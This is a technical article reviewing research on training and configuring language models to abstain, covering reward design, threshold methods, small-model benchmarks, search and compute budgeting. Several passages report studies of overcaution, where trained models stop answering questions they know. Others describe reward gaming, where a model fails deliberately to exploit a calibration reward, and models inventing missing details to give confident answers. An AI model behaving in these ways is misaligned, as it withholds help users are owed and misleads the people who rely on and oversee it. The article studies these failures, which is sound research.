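Suppose the model gives five replies to a question. If three are wrong and two are abstentions, the average score is −0.6. An abstention scores 0, which is above that average, so training makes abstention more likely. If three are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.4, so training makes abstention less likely. The effect reverses where right and wrong answers are equally common, which is the 50% threshold for λ = 1. If abstentions also scored −1, all five replies in the first case would score the same and the model would learn nothing from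 them.

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model search results for each question. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Coverage fell from 92% to 76%, and risk fell from 47% to 26%. Liquid AI also trains its small models to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation uses similar rewards with an adjustable penalty.

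### Why trained models can stop answering

Training with an error penalty can also teach a model to decline questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer. The same parameters handle every question, so the model starts to decline the easy ones too. The points available on easy questions should correct this, but the model answers so rarely that it almost never earns them.

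The mathematics shows how this correction fades. If the model answers a question with probability p and is right with probability q when it does, the push on its tendency to answer is

p(1 − p) × [q(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, q(1 + λ) − λ, is the expected score from answering. The rest is a standard safeguard that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Here v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ is its value before training, and β is the strength of the pull. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both parts. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the reward and the safeguard weaken together.

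Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, the score of a model that never answers, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. To spot the problem, a developer has to track coverage, especially on questions the model is known to get right.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1%, although it still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in training, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering most of these questions again.

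The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of the developer's chosen penalty, λ, for wrong answers. GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a value of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if λ were 1. With λ set to 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but training would encourage any answer with a chance above 50%.

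The same division probably helps explain why changing the reward for abstaining has uneven effects. Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL to train several versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards for abstaining. With a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division makes a gap of 0.1 between their rewards count as much as a gap of 1.

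Wei and colleagues had more control over abstention on CRAG, where rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining led the model to abstain on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Zhang and colleagues tried the same three rewards on three models and three question sets, without search results. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Retraining with a different reward is therefore an expensive and unreliable way to change how often a model answers.

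However, TruthRL hasn't led to total collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it uses a penalty of 1, which GRPO leaves unchanged, and that answering everything may gain points on its training questions. They chose their own questions so that answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. TruthRL does have milder effects when the model has no search results, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on CRAG from 79% to 34%.

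Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only afterwards. The model receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where c is its reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right answers also receive a bonus of more than 1, which prevents the model from failing deliberately. Without the bonus, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly would average 0.79 by reporting its confidence accurately, but 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. In tests with a bonus of 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

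### Training for accuracy, then setting a threshold

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar design by asking what TruthRL actually improves. Their formula, given earlier, separates answering ability (the net gain in right answers) from distinguishing ability (the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong). At the same coverage, how much better TruthRL looks at distinguishing depends on the confidence score in the comparison:

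| What decides when to abstain | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|
| Threshold on token probabilities | 59.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.8% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL training | 84.3% |

TruthRL looks much better at choosing when to abstain than a threshold on token probabilities, but it has no such advantage over a threshold on semantic entropy. In the earlier example of Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, TruthRL's better answers lowered risk by 6.1 points compared with the semantic entropy threshold, and its slightly worse choice of abstentions raised risk by 0.2 points.

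TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select) therefore trains the model only to answer better, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and uses a threshold to decide when to abstain. The table compares its average risk with that of three methods that train the model to abstain. The third, UCPO, adjusts the value of abstaining during training. Within each row, all the systems answer the same share of questions.

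| Method that trains abstention | Its own risk | Untrained model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward of 0 for abstaining) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With a probe as its confidence signal, TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points, UCPO by 9.4 and TruthRL by 1.5. The two larger gaps are weak evidence for accuracy training, because an untrained model with a threshold also beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The 1.5-point gap is an average over three versions of TruthRL, and the gap with the version in the table is only 0.9 points. The 1.5-point gap also comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, on which TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points better on average.

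The stronger argument for TAPS is that it does about as well as TruthRL and leaves coverage adjustable. One trained model can serve a trivia app at 90% coverage and a medical service at 30%, with a different threshold for each. With TruthRL, the developer would have to train a separate model for each, with no guarantee that either would reach the intended coverage.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case. The damage to confidence signals was worst for token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes held up better because the researchers trained a new one for each new model. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore refit any probe and recalibrate the threshold before relying on either.

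### The case for training abstention in

Training makes the most sense when the developer doesn't control the software around the model. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't make users add a filter, but a trained habit of abstaining comes with the model. Training also adds no computation per question, whereas semantic entropy in the TAPS tests required generating ten extra answers. A probe adds almost no computation per question, but someone still has to install it.

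The best evidence for training is how well TruthRL's results carried over to other question sets, since Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% of questions and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, averaged over CRAG and three other sets, all with search results. On GSM8K, where the "I don't know" labels had failed badly, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. But on MuSiQue, where each question requires several connected facts, about half of the answers the trained model gave were still wrong.

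Terven and colleagues tested all three approaches on one model, Qwen3-14B. The table shows their TriviaQA results, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0.

| What decides when to abstain | Coverage | Risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
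| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Threshold on a trained add-on | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The prompt did worst by a wide margin, and reinforcement learning was not clearly better than a simple threshold. The add-on that did best was also trained, but it evaluates finished answers from outside the model, so the operator can still adjust the threshold. It also took less time to train, about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours for reinforcement learning.

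Reinforcement learning didn't make the model easy to steer through the prompt either. In the version that scored best, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only 2 points. The reward may partly explain this. If all eight sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher threshold subtracts the same amount from each reward, so the differences between the rewards don't change.

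These results are only weak evidence against training a model to abstain. Each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions, while the add-on learned from 2,000. The differences between the four versions also varied with the random starting conditions. A longer run with more varied replies might do better.

A developer can also combine training with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a version of Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL. At low coverage, the combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS on two of three question sets. But the probe can only withhold more answers. It can't recover answers that the model has learned not to give. The developer should therefore train for mild caution and let each operator raise the threshold from there.

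## Small models that know little

A confidence threshold can withhold a small model's wrong answers, but it can't supply the facts the model lacks. Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, released LFM3-1.7B in October 2026. According to its *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the model has 1.7 billion parameters, fits in about 1 gigabyte when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, typical for English, that is roughly 90 terabytes of text, or 90,000 times the size of the compressed model.

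A small model has to discard nearly all the information in its training text. Grammar and arithmetic take up little room, because one rule covers many sentences or sums. But each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, enough to pick one date out of 365, and the model must also link each date to a name. More training text can reinforce the facts that come up often, but it doesn't increase the model's capacity.

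Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models clearly tend to answer more AA-Omniscience questions correctly but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's small Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some larger models. One likely reason is that a model needs much less capacity to recognize the limits of its knowledge than to store the knowledge itself. For example, a model would need to learn a thousand separate facts to give the birthdays of a thousand little-known people, but only one habit to decline to give them.

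### What changed in LFM2.5-8B-A1B

In May 2026, Liquid AI released LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the successor to LFM2-8B-A1B, a model of the same size from October 2025. Artificial Analysis' *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* lists 8.3 billion parameters, with 1.5 billion active for each token. All the parameters can hold facts, but the processing each token needs depends mostly on the number of active ones. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) rates the older model about as good as models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

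To reduce hallucinations, Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning on a wide range of knowledge questions. The reward depends on avg@k, the model's average success over *k* tries at the same question. The announcement gives no formula, but repeated tries help distinguish knowledge from luck. A model that gets a question right in seven of eight tries probably knows the answer and should be encouraged to give it, while one that is right only once probably made a lucky guess and should be encouraged to abstain. With a single try, training would sometimes reward the lucky guess.

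In Liquid AI's AA-Omniscience results for the two models, the newer model got 8.67% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 36.53%. That rate is the share of the remaining 91.33% that it answered wrongly, so it gave about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong | 86 | 33 |
| Abstained or partially correct | 7 | 58 |
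| Coverage | 93% | 42% |
| Share of answers that were right | 8% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate | 92.5% | 36.5% |
| Net score | −78 | −25 |

(Coverage here leaves out partially correct replies.)

The newer model scores better at any λ because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But it still gives nearly four wrong answers for every right one, so on questions this hard it scores above 0, which a model that never answered would get, only if λ is below about 0.26.

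The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the abstention reward. Liquid AI also increased the training text from 12 trillion to 38 trillion tokens, made the model reason before it answers, and added large-scale reinforcement learning for other skills. To isolate the reward's effect, Liquid AI would have to train the same model with and without it.

Better abstention can't explain the whole change. If the older model had withheld only wrong answers until its coverage fell to 42%, only 17% of its remaining answers would have been right, compared with 21% for the newer model. The newer model must therefore also answer correctly some questions that the older one got wrong. Still, tripling the training text added only 1.3 right answers per 100 questions, as expected if capacity to store facts was the main limit. The newer model may know somewhat more than this suggests,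 since it may have withheld some right answers.

The results also don't show how well the newer model chooses when to abstain, because they don't include its accuracy when it has to answer every question. An accuracy of 21% would mean its abstentions are no better than random, while 9% would mean it withholds no right answers.

### Models of similar size

Liquid AI tested several other models on the same benchmark. The table converts five of those results in the same way.

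| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion | 9 | 33 | 42% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 8 | 59 | 67% | 12% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 7 billion | 9 | 85 | 94% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 17 | 69 | 86% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 19 | 70 | 89% | 21% |

LFM2.5-8B-A1B answers about as many questions correctly as Gemma 4 E4B and Granite 4.0 H Tiny but gets far fewer wrong.

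Qwen3.5-4B is a stronger alternative to LFM2.5-8B-A1B because it gets twice as many questions right with half the parameters. If software withheld about half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers at random, reducing its coverage to 42%, it would give about 8 right answers and 34 wrong ones per 100 questions, almost exactly the same as LFM2.5-8B-A1B. A developer who can add even a mediocre confidence threshold may therefore do better with Qwen3.5-4B, although it needs more processing for each token. LFM2.5-8B-A1B suits a developer who wants a cautious model without building a filter.

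Parameter count is also a loose guide to net score among Liquid AI's own models. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports a net score of −24.90 for a model with 24 billion parameters, almost the same as the −24.70 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Size limits how many facts a model can store, but training determines how much of that capacity is used for facts and how readily the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

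### Useful caution or near-silence

Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B as having the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, on the current version of AA-Omniscience. That rate alone doesn't show how often the model answers, but Liquid AI's own results on the benchmark's public questions do, because they include accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Share of answers that were right | Net score |
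|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7 | 7 | 14% | 52% | 0.5 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 9 | 42 | 51% | 17% | −33 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9 | 14 | 23% | 39% | −5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10 | 25 | 35% | 28% | −15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 73 | 89% | 18% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13 | 41 | 54% | 24% | −28 |

The public questions seem to be a fair sample. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991. But results from Liquid AI's May and October tables are not comparable, since Gemma 4 E4B scored −51 in one and −15 in the other.

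LFM3-1.7B declines to answer almost every question on this test, but its abstentions are far from random. If they were random, the model would get about 52% of the questions right when forced to answer them all. That is implausible for such a small model, since none of the others in the table gets more than 16% right. The same argument is much weaker for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which would have to get only 21% right.

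LFM3-1.7B gives about 2 fewer right answers than its larger predecessor, LFM2.5-2.6B, but 35 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile at almost any λ. It does better than a system that never answers only if λ is below about 1.1. For questions about medicine doses with a λ of 9, not answering would be better. In everyday use, the model's coverage would probably be much higher than 14%, because the benchmark consists of questions that only an expert would be likely to answer.

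A more knowledgeable model provides a clearer example of useful caution. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model attempts 53% of the questions, while its predecessor attempted 77%. Wrong answers fell from about 41 to 18 per 100 questions, while right answers rose from 32 to 34.

Some newer small models get more questions right without trying to answer all of them. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026) imply that Nanbeige4.3-3B, with 4.2 billion parameters, and Qwen3.8 27B both answer about 41 of 100 questions. Nanbeige4.3-3B gets 19 right and 22 wrong, and Qwen3.8 27B gets 17 right and 24 wrong. Because they answer about the same number of questions, their error rates can be compared fairly, and the much smaller model's is slightly lower.

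MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B answers about 48 questions, with 23 right and 25 wrong. Its net score of −2 is also higher than the −11 that Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on the model gives for K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B. But all four models score below the 0 that a system would get by never answering.

### Narrowing the scope

If a model knows too little to answer questions on every subject, the operator can limit it to a few and tell users which ones. A model's overall score is a poor guide to which subjects to choose. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast, a 2025 model, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. They warn that the original 600 public questions are too few for comparing models by subject, so an operator needs its own test questions.

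A model that knows few facts can still do well at a narrow task if the task supplies most of the information it needs. In Liquid AI's tests, LFM2.5-8B-A1B scored 88% on a simulated telecom help desk, where its predecessor scored 14% and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 22%. But LFM2.5-8B-A1B scored only 40% on a simulated retail help desk, where Qwen3.5-4B scored 72%. On a banking test, where the agent has to find information in a large and disorganized knowledge base, Liquid AI's 24-billion-parameter model scored 8%. One test is therefore not enough to justify declaring a scope as broad as "customer support".

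The operator can also fine-tune the model on its subject. Liquid AI presents its LFM3 models as a base for fine-tuning that a developer can do on a single graphics processor. LFM3's general benchmark scores don't show whether a fine-tuned version would be reliable, so the operator has to test that version separately. The test should include questions just outside the declared scope, because users will ask them.

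### Looking facts up

A search tool gives the model facts that its parameters don't hold. For knowledge-heavy work, Liquid AI recommends combining its 24-billion-parameter model with web search or a collection of documents. How much this helps depends on the model. The table shows Liquid AI's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
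|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.4% | 17.5% |

With tools, LFM3-1.7B nearly doubled its score and overtook Qwen3.5-4B, which scored slightly lower with tools than without. It's unclear from these scores whether Qwen3.5-4B searched for the wrong things, misread what it found or didn't search when it should have. LFM3-1.7B still failed to answer about 86% of the questions correctly, so a model with a search tool still needs to be able to abstain.

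A model also has to understand what it finds. On questions about long documents, LFM3-1.7B scored 53% and LFM2.5-2.6B scored 6%. For a model like LFM2.5-2.6B, short passages are safer than whole reports.

It is less certain that small models can judge when to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with little knowledge may not understand a question's context or acronyms well enough to search for the right thing. A model with a poor sense of its own knowledge, they add, may search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. They suggest that models with low knowledge but few hallucinations, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could be good at passing questions to tools, but their benchmark doesn't test this because it gives models no tools.

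*From Search to Decision* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on training models to find information, reports gains in deciding when to search, refining queries and searching within a budget. But it says that predicting how useful a search will be is still an open problem. A model that knows it lacks an answer may still not know whether a search will find it. For example, it may correctly judge that it doesn't know who founded a village school, then waste a search because no page names the founder.

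The decision matters less when searching is cheap. Suppose a search costs *s* and gives the model a probability *q* of being right afterwards. If searching is better than abstaining, the model should answer from memory only when

p > q − s/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the model should answer from memory only when it is more than 85% confident. If searching carries no penalty (s = 0), the threshold rises to 90%. A small model should then look up almost everything, and a developer can require a search for every factual question. Judging when to search matters more when each search is slow or uses up a limited allowance.

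### Handing over the question

When search isn't available or doesn't help, the system can forward the question to a larger model or a person. An abstention can trigger this, so a small model that abstains often makes a better first stage than one that knows more but guesses more. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Qwen3.5-4B would forward at most 11 of 100 questions and leave the user with 73 wrong answers, while LFM3-1.7B would forward 86 and leave 7 wrong answers.

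For questions this hard, though, skipping the small model would be more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the current version's questions right. If LFM3-1.7B answers first, 7 of its 14 answers are right, while Fable 5.2 would probably get 11 to 14 of those questions right. Using the small model therefore avoids 14 calls to the larger one but loses roughly 4 to 7 right answers. The trade would be better on easier questions, because a small model can answer more of them and is right more often.

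The same arithmetic applies when questions are sent to a person. At the support company from the earlier example, an employee's time costs $10 per question and a wrong answer costs $40. If LFM3-1.7B kept its 14 answers to such hard questions, its 7 errors would cost about $280, while sending all 14 questions to the employee would cost about $140.

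## Dividing a fixed compute budget between more answers and better ones

When a system checks an answer, tries again or passes a question to a larger model, it uses compute that could have gone to other questions. With a fixed budget, each unit of compute should go where it adds the most expected value, measured by the earlier score, in which a wrong answer loses λ. The system should stop working on a question when the same compute would add more expected value on another one.

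### A thousand samples

Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 samples (complete attempts at an answer) and has at least 1,000 questions waiting. Half of the questions are easy, and a sample has a 90% chance of being right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 30%. The system can't tell the two kinds apart. If it takes one sample for each of 1,000 questions, it gets 450 easy and 150 hard questions right on average, or 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones.

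The system could instead take five samples for each of 200 questions and answer only when at least four agree. The chance that at least four samples are right is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or about 92%, for an easy question and about 3% for a hard one. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the system gives about 95 right answers.

The number of wrong answers depends on how often the model's wrong samples agree. If they scatter over many different answers, four of them almost never match, so the system gives almost no wrong answers. If all the wrong samples for a question give the same answer, at least four agree on it for 53% of the hard questions, and the system gives 53 wrong answers.

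Compared with answering everything, the five-sample plan gives up 505 right answers. If the samples' errors are spread across different wrong answers, the plan avoids 400 wrong answers, so it scores higher when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is above about 1.26. If the errors fall on the same wrong answer, the plan avoids only 347, and λ must be above about 1.46. In that case the plan also scores below zero once λ passes 1.8, so it beats both answering everything and answering nothing only when λ is between about 1.46 and 1.8.

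A check that uses less compute is often better. The table adds a plan in which the system samples two answers to each of 500 questions and responds only if they agree. It also adds a middle case in which half of the wrong samples for each question give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered across different answers.

| Plan | Right | Wrong, if errors scatter | Wrong, if half coincide | Wrong, if all coincide |
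|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample for each of 1,000 questions | 600 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 samples for each of 500, both agree | 225 | 0 | 31 | 125 |
| 5 samples for each of 200, four agree | 95 | 0 | 5 | 53 |

If errors scatter, two samples catch them all, and the other three are wasted. If all errors coincide, the two-sample plan beats the five-sample plan at every λ for which either is better than not answering. Five samples are best only in the middle case, where the most common wrong answer often appears twice in a row but rarely four times in five, and only for λ between about 5 and 18.

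The system can also stop sampling a question once it is certain whether four of five samples will agree. If wrong answers differ from one another, this takes an average of 3.8 samples per question instead of five. The same 1,000 samples then cover about 265 questions instead of 200 and give about 126 right answers instead of 95.

Knowing which questions are easy would help much more. Two samples for each of the 500 easy questions would give 405 right answers and at most 5 wrong ones. A model that can estimate its chance of answering correctly before it starts, like the small models that Yang and colleagues trained, may therefore save more compute than a better way of counting votes.

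### Where the next sample should go

The best use of an extra sample depends on whether something can recognise a right answer when it appears. If so, one right sample is enough. For this case, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gain from one more sample as

p(1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a sample is right and k is the number of samples already taken. The gains for the easy and hard questions are:

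| Samples already taken | Easy question (p = 0.9) | Hard question (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.103 |

Each further sample for a question adds less than the one before. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that it is therefore exactly optimal to always give the next sample to the question where it adds the most. With 1,000 samples for 250 easy and 250 hard questions, this rule gives each easy question one sample and each hard question three. The model then solves about 389 questions at least once, compared with 375 if every question gets two samples.

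Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, notes that one more attempt is most valuable on questions of intermediate difficulty. The value peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of samples already taken. After one sample, another attempt adds the most on questions with a 50% chance of success, and after four samples, on those with a 20% chance. Very hard questions are a poor use of the budget even with a perfect checker.

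The rule suits code with thorough automatic tests. Without a checker, extra samples do little good on the hard questions in the example, because only 3% of them reach four right answers out of five. The system should instead use the compute to confirm answers to easy questions, and abstain on the hard ones.

In practice the system has to estimate p. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* takes a few samples for every question to do this, then divides the rest of the budget. The first few samples are informative only if wrong answers differ from one another. If they do, two samples agree on 81% of the easy questions and 9% of the hard ones. If all wrong answers to a question are the same, two samples agree on 82% and 58%, which makes easy and hard questions difficult to distinguish.

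*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each question the amount of compute that maximizes expected accuracy minus a penalty per unit of compute. A higher penalty lowers total compute, so a simple search finds the penalty at which the total equals the budget. A small model then learns to predict the right amount for each question from features that take little compute to extract. A designer who cares about errors can replace expected accuracy with the expected score at the chosen λ.

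With that change, a sample has value only if it could change what the system does. Suppose λ is 3 and the system is 70% confident, so it would abstain and score 0. One more sample has a 70% chance of matching its current answer, which would raise confidence to 85%, and a 30% chance of differing, which would lower it to 35%. At 85%, answering has an expected score of 0.4, so the sample adds 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and the system should take it if the compute it uses is worth less than that. If the system is 95% confident and another sample could only move that to 90% or 98%, it would answer either way, so the sample adds nothing. This calculation covers only the next sample, so it can miss cases where two more samples together would change the decision.

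Re-asking only the doubtful questions is a simple version of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), a model answered 12,032 questions and was then prompted again on the 7,347 where it had been uncertain. Overall accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. The second prompt corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 right answers wrong. Answers to the remaining questions were already about 89% correct, which left much less room for improvement. But the second prompt also differed from the first, so some of the gain may come from better instructions, which would have required no extra compute if the model had received them at the start.

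### Abandoning an answer partway

A long chain of reasoning can go wrong early, and every token after that is wasted. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose using a small probe to estimate, at every token, the chance that the finished answer will be right. The system abandons the attempt when that chance falls below the value of the fallback, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A λ of 3 corresponds to a fallback value of 0.75, the usual threshold.

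Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule never scores worse than finishing every answer or deciding before the model starts. A single check at a later point can beat the rule if attempts that look hopeless sometimes recover, for example when the model corrects its own mistake.

The rule was tested on two small models with OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-3-mini gets 16% of the problems right when it answers them all. When the system abandoned 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Per 100 problems, Phi-3-mini then gave about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 right and 84 wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 43% right when it answers every problem. When 90% were abandoned, 91% of its remaining answers were right with the rule, compared with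 75% for the best fixed-point method.

Deciding whether to skip a question before the model starts saves more tokens than stopping partway, because the system uses no tokens on the questions it skips. The stopping rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding in advance when it abandoned a tenth of the questions, and 92–95% as many when it abandoned nine-tenths. The rule doesn't weigh token use against the expected gain from finishing. A system that does should stop sooner, once that gain no longer justifies the remaining tokens.

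### Longer reasoning and the tendency to answer

Giving a model more time to reason is the most common way to spend extra compute on a question. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested how this interacts with a confidence threshold. They gave two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. They set reasoning lengths between 500 and 8,000 tokens, adding "Wait" if the model tried to finish early and cutting it off at the limit. The system gave an answer only if the answer's token probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

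With the threshold at 0, the models answered every question, and longer reasoning raised accuracy. It also made R1-32B more confident in its right answers, so more of them passed the stricter thresholds. But at high thresholds, accuracy among the answered questions sometimes fell with longer reasoning. After brief reasoning, only answers to the easiest problems passed, and nearly all of them were right. With more reasoning, answers to harder problems also passed, and some of those were wrong.

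Longer reasoning can be worthwhile even when it lowers selective accuracy. Suppose short reasoning gives 5 answers, all right, and long reasoning gives 20, of which 17 are right. Selective accuracy drops from 100% to 85%, but the system gains 12 right answers and only 3 wrong ones. That is an improvement if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, is below 4 and the gain justifies the extra compute.

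Jurayj and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores with an error penalty of 1 as well as with no penalty. The two models looked similar without the penalty. With a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.95, both scored much higher than they did without a threshold, and R1-32B clearly beat s1-32B at longer reasoning lengths. The test had only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by more than 3 points, and small dips mean little.

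Every AIME problem has an answer, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models do worse when some questions have none. The benchmark combines 20 question sets and includes more than 35,000 questions that models should decline to answer because they lack a key detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

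Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, and abstention also declined in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Raising the reasoning limit of one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models often noted the missing information while reasoning, then invented a value and gave a definite answer.

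The two studies are compatible. Jurayj and colleagues used a threshold outside the model, on questions where more work could lead to the right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the model's own decision to abstain, on questions where more work could only produce a guess. In both studies, longer reasoning made an answer more likely.

Newer models show much the same problem with unanswerable questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop early if it was. The reasoning versions still abstained less reliably than the ordinary versions, and they reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable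 ones. They needed at most about the first quarter of that reasoning to identify what was missing, so most of the remaining compute was probably wasted.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested whether models abstain when they should while planning a robot's actions from a photograph and an instruction. The right response to all 6,069 instructions was to abstain, for example when the robot was told to hand over a rubber duck that wasn't in the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstained less at higher reasoning settings, perhaps because they used the extra reasoning to devise workarounds. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to abstain raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%. The test included no instructions that the robot should have followed, so it didn't measure how many of those the policy would block.

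The effect varies by model and reasoning length. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash psychiatric cases, some without enough information for a diagnosis. The model diagnosed 24.2% of the incomplete cases without reasoning first, 18.9% with 128 tokens of reasoning and 23.2% with 2,048. With 2,048 tokens, it also abstained on 71.4% of the cases that had enough information. On SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues found that more reasoning raised the rate of wrong answers by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 but lowered it by about 12 for Grok-3 mini. Reductions like Grok's came mainly from models abstaining more often. A designer who changes the reasoning length should therefore remeasure coverage and risk and reset any threshold.

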